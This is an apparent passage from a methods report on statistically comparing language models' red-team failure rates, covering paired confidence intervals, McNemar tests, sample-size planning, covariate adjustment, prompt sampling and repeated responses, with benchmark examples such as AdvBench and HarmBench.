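The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 paired standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 3.5 to 19.8 points. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average, over 9,100 simulated settings with 10 to 100 pairs. When no prompts are discordant, the interval has zero width.

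The exact conditional interval did even worse, at 78%, and the invented data show why. The method first finds an exact interval for the share of discordant prompts that go against A, which for seven out of seven is 59% to 100%. It then converts this to a risk difference by assuming that the true rate of discordant prompts is exactly the observed 7 in 60. The resulting interval is 2.1 to 11.7 points. Its upper limit equals the estimate, so an evaluator would wrongly conclude that A can't be more than 11.7 points worse.

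Newcombe's preferred simple method starts with a score interval for each model's failure rate, which is 8.1% to 26.1% for A and 0.9% to 11.4% for B. It then combines the widths of these intervals using the correlation between the models' results. Because a small sample can exaggerate this correlation, the method lowers it, here from 0.44 to 0.31. The method's intervals for the difference contained the true value 97% of the time on average and never less than 90%.

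Toshiro Tango's 1998 score interval contains every candidate difference θ for which the following statistic is between −1.96 and 1.96:

T(θ) = (f − g − nθ) / √[ n × (2q + θ(1 − θ)) ]

Here q is the probability that only B fails, re-estimated by maximum likelihood for each θ. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the closed form for q. At θ = 0, T equals McNemar's z, so the interval excludes zero exactly when McNemar's z test is significant.

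| 95% interval | Limits (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Wald, unpaired | 1.6 to 21.8 |
| Paired Wald | 3.5 to 19.8 |
| Exact conditional | 2.1 to 11.7 |
| Newcombe | 2.9 to 22.3 |
| Tango | 4.9 to 22.2 |

The Newcombe and Tango intervals extend further above the estimate than below it, which is reasonable when one model's failure rate is close to zero. Tango's interval is the natural one to report with McNemar's test. *Paired contrasts*, the documentation for the R package ratesci, describes a newer version of Tango's method that corrects for skewness and for a slight bias in the variance. The package calculates both versions.

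### How many prompts pairing saves

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain from pairing using question-by-question results from a public leaderboard for five open-weight models on four benchmarks. For each of the 40 comparisons between two models, Kotawala calculated how many questions a test would need for 80% power at the 5% level. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The ratio was between 1.60 and 2.75 in the middle half of the comparisons and ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 overall.

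When two models have similar scores, the ratio is close to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their results. A ratio of 2.15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. The general formula for the number of shared prompts is

N = 7.85 × [ variance of A + variance of B − 2ρ × √(variance of A × variance of B) ] / (difference in rates)²

where each variance is the model's failure rate times one minus that rate, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power at the 5% level. If A's true failure rate is 10% and B's is 5%, N is about 430 when the models' failures are unrelated. It falls to about 230 for a correlation of 0.5, and to about 150 if A fails on every prompt that B fails on.

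Kotawala's comparisons involve general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, where the models often answer most questions correctly but still make many mistakes. Red-team results may not correlate as strongly. When each model fails on 5% of prompts, a correlation of 0.5 means that slightly more than half of each model's failures are on prompts where the other also fails. Two versions of one model might well overlap that much, but models with different safety training might not. Even with the greatest overlap its totals allow, the invented evaluation has a ratio of only 1.55.

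Pairing can still greatly increase a study's power when the paired outcomes are correlated. Hengelbrock and colleagues simulated a non-inferiority trial with 507 patients, an 80% success rate on both treatments and a 5-point margin. Power was 63% when a patient's two outcomes were unrelated and 80% when their correlation was 0.37.

Planning software makes it easy to overstate the gain from pairing. Some calculators return the number of prompts per model for an unpaired test, and a user might multiply this by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing. Kotawala shows that for three common tools or formulas, including G*Power and R's pwr package, this gives about half the correct number. For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation ρ of 0.3, it gives 515 questions instead of the required 1,028. Those formulas apply the correction to only one model's variance, but the variance of the difference depends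 on both.

The choice of test can matter even on a large benchmark. On the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Gemma 7B alone was right on 295 and Llama 3 8B alone on 249. McNemar's z gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054.

### When pairing isn't possible

An outside reader usually can't pair published results. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, explain that you can calculate a standard error from two rates and a sample size for independent groups, but not for matched pairs. If we again treat the published rates from Anthropic's computer-use test as 16 failures for Mythos 5.1 and 7 for Opus 5 on 112 tasks, the exact McNemar p-value could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.093. It is below 0.05 only if Mythos 5.1 also failed at least three of the seven tasks that Opus 5 failed.

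When one model fails on every prompt or on none, the paired results can be worked out from the two models' totals. DeepSeek R1 failed on all 50 of Cisco's prompts, and the second-worst model failed on 48. If both received the same prompts, exactly two pairs were discordant, and the exact p-value is 0.5.

Hirji and Fagerland also show how to recover the pair counts when a study reports a McNemar p-value. In their example, a study of 60 matched pairs of patients with severe sepsis, 70% of those with a fungal infection died, compared with 50% of those without one. The p-value of 0.023 corresponds to a z of 2.27. The two death counts differ by 12, so the number of discordant pairs is (12/2.27)², or about 28, split 20 to 8. This gives a 95% interval of 3.5 to 37 percentage points for the difference in death rates. Evaluators could spare readers this work by publishing the number of prompts that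 both models failed, which they can do without disclosing anything about the prompts themselves.

Without that number, the unpaired methods are usually a cautious substitute. In the simulations in *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses*, treating matched patients as independent made 95% intervals about 5% to 17% too long, and they contained the true difference 96% to 98% of the time. The unpaired methods are cautious only if the two models' results on the same prompts are positively correlated, which is likely when some prompts are harder than others for both models, but not certain.

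Missing responses also break pairs. Dropping every prompt without two usable responses keeps the comparison balanced but wastes data. In Hengelbrock and colleagues' planning example, where 20% of patients lacked one of their two outcomes, an analysis of complete pairs needed 634 patients, while a regression grouped by patient, which also uses the incomplete pairs, needed 590. The regression assumes that whether an outcome is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. That assumption is doubtful in red-teaming if a provider's filter blocks mainly the responses that a judge would have called harmful.

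If two models answered different prompts, their responses cannot be paired, even when both prompt sets cover the same harm categories. This happens when developers write their own private sets, or when an evaluator compares a new model with an old result whose prompts are no longer available. These are two-sample comparisons, and the mix of prompts can favour one model by chance, so the exact, stratified and regression methods serve the same purpose here as they do in trials.

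## Which methods hold their error rate in small samples

On the invented evaluation, the methods described so far give two-sided p-values from 0.005 for the paired Wald test to about 0.24 for the raw-difference exact test. A low p-value means little if a method often produces low p-values when two models are equally safe. Statisticians check this by simulating thousands of data sets in which both groups have the same true rate, running the test on each, and counting how often it wrongly reports a difference.

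### Ten methods on simulated trials

Schnuerch and colleagues simulated randomized trials with 30, 60, 90, 120 or 150 patients in total. The control group's response rate was always 20%, and the treatment raised it by 0, 15 or 30 percentage points. Each patient had two yes/no characteristics, each of which multiplied the odds of a response by 1, 1.5 or 3. At the strongest setting, a control patient's chance of responding ranged from 7% to 39%. They simulated 50,000 trials for each of the 45 scenarios. The table summarizes how the ten methods performed in the smaller trials.

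| Method | False alarms with 30 patients | Power | 95% interval when there is a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suissa-Shuster exact test | Below 5% | Lowest | – |
| Mantel-Haenszel test | Close to 5% | Fairly low | – |
| Mantel-Haenszel difference, Sato | Too many | Medium | Misses too often |
| Mantel-Haenszel difference, modified | Too many | Medium | Misses too often |
| G-computation, Ge | Far too many | Highest | Misses too often |
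| G-computation, Ye | Far too many | Highest | Misses too often |
| G-computation, bootstrap | Too many | Medium | Fairly close to 95% |
| G-computation, score test | Too many | Medium | Misses too often |
| G-computation, Liu and Xi | Well below 5% | Fairly low | Very close to 95% |
| G-computation, Firth | Well below 5% | Fairly low | Very close to 95% |

The Ge and Ye methods have high power partly because they reject the null hypothesis too easily, which also makes them detect more real differences. With a 15-point difference, every method had low power, rising from about 10% with 30 patients to about 60% with 150. With a 30-point difference, power reached nearly 99% at 150 patients. By 120 patients, most false-alarm rates were acceptably close to 5%.

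The Mantel-Haenszel test and the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference use the same strata but behave differently in small trials. The test calculates its variance assuming the treatments are equal, while a Wald test of the risk difference uses the observed rates. An evaluator who reports a Mantel-Haenszel p-value should therefore say which one it came from.

Separation, the main computational problem for g-computation, never occurred in trials with more than 90 patients. When the treatment caused it, nearly every method tended to produce extra false positives. The Mantel-Haenszel test had no defined result in about 0.16% of the 30-patient trials, because every patient in those trials had the same outcome.

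Schnuerch and colleagues recommend the Suissa-Shuster or Mantel-Haenszel test when strictly controlling false alarms matters most. For continuous covariates, they suggest Liu and Xi's variance or Firth's penalty. They regard the score test and the bootstrap as compromises between limiting false alarms and maintaining power. For estimating a difference, Liu and Xi's method is better than Firth's, which gave equally good intervals but shrank the estimate towards zero.

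The Suissa-Shuster test's conservatism must be part of the reason for its low power, which Schnuerch and colleagues attribute to the lack of covariate adjustment. The test also had the lowest power when the covariates had no effect on the outcome. Their formula orders outcomes by the raw difference. At a 20% response rate, the false-alarm rate of that version levels off at about 1.4%, however large the trial. They report that the rate in their simulation gradually approached 5%, which would fit the standardized ordering better, so the simulation is weak evidence about how the raw-difference version performs.

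### Why the variances were too small

Schnuerch and colleagues suggest that part of the excess in false alarms arose because the variance didn't match the effect being tested. Ge's variance is for the average effect among the patients in the trial, but the simulation judged every method on the average effect in the population those patients came from. The variance for the population effect needs an extra term to account for differences in the treatment's effect between types of patient.

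This explanation doesn't fit the false alarms well. In the scenarios without a treatment effect, the effect was zero for every type of patient, so the missing term was zero. Ye's variance does target the population average, yet it produced about as many false alarms as Ge's. Even in the scenarios with a treatment effect, the missing term was less than 1% of the total variance, judging from the published response probabilities.

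Overfitting is a more likely cause. The regression has four coefficients, for the intercept, the treatment and the two characteristics. With 30 patients, the average leverage (a patient's influence on their own prediction) is 4/30, so the uncorrected variance is roughly 13% too small. If the estimated effect otherwise followed the normal curve, this would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 6.8%. Liu and Xi's HC3 correction makes the variance too large instead, which would lower the rate to about 3.5%. With 120 patients, the rates would be about 5.4% without the correction and 4.6% with it, which would explain why the methods converge.

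### More covariates, more false alarms

Zhang and colleagues' simulations also point to overfitting. They covered three trials with yes/no outcomes: 326 patients with a 30% control rate, 326 with a 5% rate, and 80 with a 30% rate. Each scenario had 50,000 runs, a one-sided 2.5% level, and adjustment for up to three covariates. In the first trial, the Wald test could adjust for only two covariates before its false-alarm rate reached 2.6%, while the score test stayed at or below about 2.6% with three. The score test's advantage was greatest in the smaller trial, with the 5% control rate, and with more covariates.

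Even in larger samples of 500 or 1,000 patients, the false alarm rate rose substantially for every method as the number of covariates grew to as many as ten, although it rose less for the score test. The rate rose further when Zhang and colleagues fitted a Poisson regression, which was the wrong model for these data. Adjusting for a covariate that barely predicted the outcome gave the Wald test less power than not adjusting, while the score test lost almost no power.

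These results are compatible with the score test's excess false alarms in Schnuerch and colleagues' smallest trials. With 30 patients, the score test's multiplier is 2.10 instead of 1.96, which offsets a modest error in the variance but not a large one.

*A comparison of covariate adjustment approaches under model misspecification* (Tackney, Morris and colleagues, 2023) tested methods when the regression model has the wrong form. Most of the simulations used continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, in trials of 25, 50 or 100 patients. With 25 patients, g-computation underestimated its standard errors, which led to too many false positives and an apparent gain in power. Ordinary linear regression with covariate adjustment did not have this problem, even with 17 or 21 covariates and only 50 patients.

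For yes/no outcomes, Tackney and colleagues simulated only trials of 100 patients with one covariate. G-computation's intervals for the risk difference were slightly too narrow for two of the five relationships between covariate and outcome, and reasonable for the other three. They ran each scenario 1,000 times, so a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% could easily have shown a rate anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%. The study is therefore reassuring about large errors at 100 patients, but not about small ones.

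### Normal-theory intervals for small model evaluations

The studies above all simulated patients, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated language-model evaluations. They argued against using normal-theory intervals for fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the normal-theory 95% interval for one model's success rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did poorly, but the Wilson score interval did well.

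The 92.5% figure averages over all possible rates, but red-team failure rates are mostly near zero, where the ordinary interval contains the true rate much less often. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, it has a 37% chance of never failing on 100 prompts, in which case the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. At this failure rate and sample size, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

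To compare two models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each model. After x failures on n prompts, the distribution for a model's true failure rate is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The evaluator draws many pairs of rates from the two models' distributions, subtracts one rate from the other in each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. On the invented data, the interval is about 1 to 22 percentage points, and the probability that A's true failure rate is higher than B's is 98.5%.

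The starting assumption describes red-teaming poorly, since few evaluators expect a current model to fail on half of all harmful prompts. It raises the estimate for B from 3.3% to 4.8%, which has little effect on this comparison but would matter more with fewer prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-theory ones when the starting assumption was wrong.

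They also simulated two models answering the same questions, and found that every method except the Bayesian ones performed badly on small sets. But they compared the Bayesian methods only with the bootstrap and normal-theory intervals, and didn't test the score intervals designed for paired data. They mention Newcombe's score method for separate samples as an improvement but consider it harder to implement. Their results are a good reason to avoid the paired Wald interval on small sets, but don't justify preferring Bayesian intervals to Tango's or Newcombe's.

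### From a 20% response rate to a 1% failure rate

Schnuerch and colleagues leave response rates close to 0 or 1 for future work. The number of failures is a better guide to whether their findings apply than the number of prompts. In their 120-patient trials without a treatment effect, 24 patients responded on average. The invented evaluation has 11 failures in 120 model responses, which is about the number of patients who would respond in a trial of 55. If both models failed 1% of the time, an evaluator would need 1,200 prompts per model to expect 24 failures between them.

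But rarer failures don't necessarily produce more false alarms. The next table gives exact results for the ordinary Wald test when two equally safe models each answer 60 separate prompts.

| True failure rate of both models | Wald test's false-alarm rate | Chance that neither model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 30% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 9% |
| 3% | 4.0% | 3% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 6.0% | less than 0.1% |

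At a 1% failure rate, the Wald test almost never raises a false alarm, because it finds a difference only when failures split at least 4 to 0 between the models. But its interval can still be badly wrong. If A's true rate is 1% and B's is 0.5%, 41% of such evaluations will have no failures from either model. The Wald interval then runs from zero to zero, which excludes the true difference. So a low false-alarm rate is not enough to show that a method works for rare failures.

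The Mantel-Haenszel statistic is undefined when neither model fails. This was rare in the simulated trials, but it has a 30% chance of happening here. Yates's label "No verdict" would suit those evaluations.

The raw-difference exact test has the opposite weakness, in that it often misses real differences. With 60 prompts per model, it finds a difference only if one model fails on at least 12 more prompts than the other. If the true failure rates were the 15% and 3.3% observed in the invented evaluation, it would detect the difference less than 10% of the time, while the Wald test would detect it about two-thirds of the time. The recommendation to use an exact test therefore applies to red-teaming only if the test orders possible outcomes by a better measure than the raw difference.

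Small strata affect some formulas more than others. Schnuerch and colleagues' 30-patient trials averaged fewer than four patients per treatment in each of four strata, so their results cover small strata, but they didn't test the original Greenland-Robins variance formula. With five prompts per stratum, that formula underestimates the variance by 20%, which would raise the false-alarm rate to about 8%. Adding more strata of the same size wouldn't help.

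The simulated trials had no equivalent of shared prompts, which lower the error rate of an unpaired test. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, an unpaired test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 0.6%. This could eliminate the excess false alarms that Schnuerch and colleagues found, but it would also greatly reduce the test's power. For shared prompts, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake's study of paired tests is more relevant, and it supports using the mid-p version of McNemar's test.

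None of the tests in these comparisons accounts for dependence between prompts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only about 51% of the time when 100 mathematics problems came from 10 templates. That shortfall in coverage is far larger than the differences in error rate between most of the ten methods.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

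A test can hold its error rate at 5% simply because it rarely detects any difference, so an evaluator also needs to know its power. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test at the 5% level, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a 22.6% chance of detecting this fall, and HarmBench, with 400, has an 18.7% chance. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined, with 2,100 questions, has a 59.3% chance. Half of the suites have adequate power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

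Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent. The next table uses the same method with a two-sided test, and adds the number of shared prompts needed if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the number of prompts a single model must answer without a failure to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence.

| True failure rates | Separate prompts, per model | Shared prompts | Prompts without a failure, one model |
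|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 100 | 14 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 230 | 29 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 | 475 | 59 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,320 | 1,220 | 149 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 2,470 | 299 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,100 | 24,900 | 2,995 |

Testing both models on the same prompts roughly halves the required sample size, but comparing rare failure rates still takes a large set. Even if the safer model failed only on prompts where the other also failed, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 0.5% would take about 1,560 shared prompts.

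### What a run without failures establishes

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it never fails on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This upper bound is close to 3/n, the rule of three. It is 4.9% for 60 prompts, and Kaur gives 0.57% for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100. For the models that never failed on Anthropic's 300 election prompts, the bound is 0.99%.

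Kaur stresses that an evaluation can be large enough to bound one model's failure rate and still be too small to compare two. In the election test, for example, Mythos 5.1 failed about once in 300 prompts, which gives an upper bound of 1.6% on its failure rate. Each model's bound is informative, but comparing one failure with none gives a one-sided Fisher p-value of 0.5. Similarly, two models that never fail on AdvBench both have failure rates below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but the results provide no evidence about which is safer.

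The last column of the table understates how hard bounding is, because those prompt counts are enough only if the model has no failures in the whole run. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of having no failures on 299 prompts. An evaluator who wants at least an 80% chance of showing that such a model's failure rate is below 1% needs about 1,940 prompts, and can allow up to 12 failures. This is still well below the 3,679 prompts per model that the comparison requires.

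Kaur also measures evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the higher failure rate divided by its probability under the lower one. Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. For 520 prompts without a failure, with candidate rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is

(0.99 / 0.995)^520 = 0.073

so the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. A single failure in 520 would still favour the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.15, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. When the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, however, a single failure gives a ratio of 1.54 and favours the higher rate.

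How much evidence an evaluator should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two candidate rates are equally likely beforehand, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 0.01 or less. For candidate rates of 1% and 0.5%, the model must complete 915 prompts without a failure. A model with a 0.5% failure rate would pass this test only about 1% of the time. Only a model with a much lower rate is likely to pass, so an evaluator who considers 0.5% acceptable should use a rule that allows some failures.

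Effective attacks can provide more evidence than a larger set of ordinary prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With candidate harmful-response rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful responses. An attack that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence, however high its success rate. The hundred or so prompts within one adaptive campaign count as a single trial because each prompt depends on the response to the previous one.

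A stronger attack can also reduce the number of prompts needed to compare two models. If it raised their failure rates from 1% and 0.5% to 20% and 10%, each model would need about 200 separate prompts instead of 4,670. The comparison would then measure how well the models resist that attack, and their ranking might differ for ordinary harmful requests.

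## Whether the prompts are the target or a sample from it

Most of the standard errors so far depend on the prompts being a random draw from a larger population, but an evaluator may care only about the 60 prompts in the invented evaluation. If each model also always responds to a prompt in the same way, A fails on 9 and B on 2 every time. The difference is then exactly 11.7 percentage points, with no uncertainty to measure.

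Wang (2025) argues the opposite in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using an example of 100 true-or-false questions. Model A answers 50 correctly and model B answers 52, and both give the same answers every time. B certainly did better on this set. But A's score would vary across other sets of 100 similar questions with a standard deviation of 5, so a two-question lead is poor evidence that B is better in general.

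Wang accepts that the questions are sometimes the target, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. The red-teaming equivalent is a list of known jailbreaks that a new model version has to refuse. Most comparisons make the broader claim that one model is safer than another, which covers requests that nobody has tested.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If the prompt set is the target, this randomness is the only source of chance. If the set is a sample from a wider population, the choice of prompts is a second source and often the main one.

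### What randomization does in a trial

Clinical trials have another source of chance, because investigators assign patients to treatments at random. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (Berger, Bour and colleagues, 2021) explains that this makes it harder to steer sicker patients towards one treatment, and tends to make the groups alike even in characteristics that nobody measured. Random assignment can also justify the p-value under what the paper calls the randomization model, in which each patient's outcome is fixed and only the assignment is random. The p-value is then the probability that the assignment procedure would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments had equal effects. This requires no assumption about how the patients entered the trial.

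When both models answer every prompt, prompts aren't randomly assigned to models. The comparison is still balanced because both models get the same prompts, but random assignment can't justify the p-value. An analyst can still imitate a randomization test by swapping the labels A and B on each discordant prompt, which gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test, 0.016 on the invented data.

But nobody randomly assigned the labels A and B to the models on each prompt, so the calculation needs another basis. One is that the responses are random and, under the null hypothesis, both models have the same probability of failing on each prompt. The other is that the prompts are a random sample from a population in which, under the null hypothesis, A-only and B-only failures are equally common. If the prompts are fixed and the models are deterministic, neither applies, and a single discordant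 prompt proves that the models differ.

Random assignment also differs from random sampling, which trials rarely use. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023), in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, point out that patients join a trial as they arrive at the clinic and meet its entry criteria, so they form a convenience sample. Applying the result to other patients requires assuming that the treatment effect carries over to them. Msaouel and colleagues argue that the outcome rate in one treatment group means little outside the trial, but that the comparison between treatments can be useful if that assumption holds.

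Red-team sets are usually convenience samples too, but their risk differences don't generalize as easily. A gap of 11.7 points is impossible among ordinary requests if both models fail on fewer than 1% of them. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur notes that this concerns ordinary use, and that the benchmarks might resemble real attacks more closely. A confidence interval for the population therefore describes what would happen with more prompts from the same kind of source, but doesn't account for the possibility that the source is unrepresentative. For example, if the prompt writers collected their prompts by attacking model A until it failed, A would look worse than B regardless of how the variance was calculated.

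Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 is a rare case of real random sampling. It used 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench's 400, and all 50 attacks succeeded. If each attack would have the same result every time, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 21 of the 400 attacks would have failed. This conclusion doesn't depend on a hypothetical population of prompts, but it applies only to HarmBench.

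### How trial estimands correspond to NIST's two accuracies

An estimand is the quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Schnuerch and colleagues discuss two that average over all patients, following the definitions in *Estimating the variance of covariate-adjusted estimators of average treatment effects*, by Magirr, Wang and colleagues. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect in the population that the patients represent. The conditional population-average treatment effect is the average of the effects for each combination of recorded covariates, such as sex and disease severity, over the combinations observed in the trial. Schnuerch and colleagues report that Magirr and colleagues consider neither estimand universally correct and want investigators to choose one in advance. The estimated risk difference can be the same for both, but only the marginal effect needs an extra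 variance term to account for sampling a different mix of patients.

NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), makes a similar distinction for AI evaluations. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. For red-teaming, we can replace accuracy with the failure rate and subtract one model's rate from the other's.

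Generalized accuracy matches the marginal treatment effect well, since both treat the cases as a sample from a population. Benchmark accuracy and the conditional effect match less well. The conditional effect fixes only the recorded covariates, while benchmark accuracy fixes the questions themselves. With harm category as the covariate, the conditional effect assumes that every repetition has 20 prompts per category, but allows them to be different prompts. The paired standard errors for the invented evaluation show how much this matters:

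| What stays the same in a repetition | Target | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total number of prompts | Marginal effect, or generalized accuracy | 4.14 |
| The number of prompts in each category | Conditional effect | 4.07 |
| All 60 prompts, with deterministic models | Benchmark accuracy | 0 |

Choosing between the two trial estimands changes the standard error by less than 2%, while treating the prompts as fixed can reduce it to zero. An evaluator who wants results for a fixed prompt set therefore shouldn't use a variance designed for the conditional effect, such as Ge's.

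A second mismatch is that a patient in an ordinary trial receives one treatment once, so the investigator can't tell whether the patient would usually respond to it or was lucky that time. An evaluator can send a model the same prompt repeatedly and measure how often the response changes. Trials, however, have written entry criteria, which describe the intended population more precisely than "questions similar to those in the benchmark".

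NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes how the target affects the confidence interval. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the scores across questions by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, though running each question repeatedly can make them narrower. They are much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the standard deviation includes differences in difficulty between questions, which add no uncertainty when the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

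NIST lets evaluators choose whether the target is the test prompts themselves or the population they were sampled from, but asks them to state their choice. That is sensible, but the population should be the default for a claim that one model is safer than another, because readers will take such a claim to cover more than the prompts in the test.

### The variance with several responses per prompt

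Suppose each model answers each of n prompts k times. Let p_A and p_B be the models' probabilities of failing on a particular prompt, and let D be A's share of harmful responses to that prompt minus B's. Then

D = (p_A − p_B) + chance error

The first part is the true difference on that prompt, and we can call its variance across the population of prompts S. The chance error comes from the models' random choice of words. A single response with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging k independent responses divides this by k. The chance error on one prompt therefore has variance

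[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / k

Let R be the average of the expression in square brackets over the population. The chance error averages zero on every prompt, so it is uncorrelated with the true difference and the two variances add up to S + R/k. The risk difference d is the average of D over n independent prompts, which gives

variance of d = S/n + R/(nk)

The first term is the between-prompt part and the second is the within-prompt part. The between-prompt part disappears if the prompt set is the target. If the set is a sample, both parts remain, and only adding prompts can reduce the between-prompt part.

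With one response per prompt, the variance is (S + R)/n, and the data can't show how much comes from S and how much from R. In the invented evaluation, S + R is 0.103, which gives the paired standard error of 4.1 points. The next table shows how the standard error would change with more responses per prompt or more prompts, depending on how much of that total is S.

| Design | Responses per model | S is 20% of the total | S is 50% | S is 80% |
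|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 prompts, 1 response each | 60 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 60 prompts, 5 responses each | 300 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 60 prompts, 100 responses each | 6,000 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 300 prompts, 1 response each | 300 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Even when S is 20% of the total, 6,000 responses to 60 prompts give no more precision than 300 responses to 300 prompts. When S is 80%, the 5,940 responses per model beyond the first to each prompt add little precision.

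An evaluator with five responses to each of 60 prompts might treat all 300 as independent and calculate a standard error of about 1.9 points. The correct standard error for the population is between 2.5 and 3.8 points in the table, so a test at the 5% level would give false positives between 14% and 34% of the time. The 1.9 points would also be wrong for the fixed set, where the correct standard error is between 0.8 and 1.7 points. Miller warns against pooling responses this way because several answers to one question aren't independent draws. To get the correct standard error for the population, the evaluator averages the k responses to each prompt and then applies the usual paired formula to the n averages.

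### How useful repeated responses are

Repeated responses help most when each model's answers to the same prompt vary a lot and the true difference between the models is similar on every prompt. Wang measured both parts for many model pairs, mostly on mathematics and coding tests, and found that the within-question part was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the models' random answers, which would make S in the table less than 20% of the total. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the ratio of these standard errors on a software benchmark was about one to six, which would make S about 3%.

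Wang suggests that language models find the same questions hard because they learn from similar data in similar ways. These results all come from tests with correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether they apply elsewhere. Developers' safety policies and training may differ more, and if they do, S would make up a larger share in red-teaming. Repeated responses are most promising for comparing two versions of the same model.

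Miller calculates how much repeated answers reduce the variance of one model's average score when question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two answers per question reduce it by a third, four by half, and no number by more than two-thirds. In a paired comparison on 198 questions, Miller finds that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The example's stated correlation of 0.5 implies 12.9 and 6.8 points.) The difficulty of harmful prompts is seldom spread this evenly, because models refuse many of them nearly every time, and repeating those prompts adds little.

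Tests with the same average score can also differ in how much they benefit from extra attempts at each question. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more between questions on the task about tables of data, and more between attempts at the same question on the task about logical fallacies, so extra attempts would be more useful on the logical fallacies task.

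Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the within-prompt part of the variance, unless the low temperature is itself of interest. If a model fails on one prompt 30% of the time and on another 70% of the time, a temperature of zero may turn these rates into 0% and 100%. The responses to each prompt become more consistent, but the prompts differ more from one another, so variance moves from R to S, where repetition can't reduce it. Wang saw this shift on a coding test, where the choice of questions contributed more at a temperature of 0.2 and the randomness in the models' answers contributed more at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

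### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses.

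The 18% to 28% figures are the shares of prompts whose label changed at least once across repeated responses, not the rate at which a single response is misleading. If each response to a prompt has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, there is a 64% chance of seeing at least one change in 20 responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the most common label 92.5% of the time. Three labels also allow more changes than a yes/no count. The average share of prompts with a change was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as failure, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

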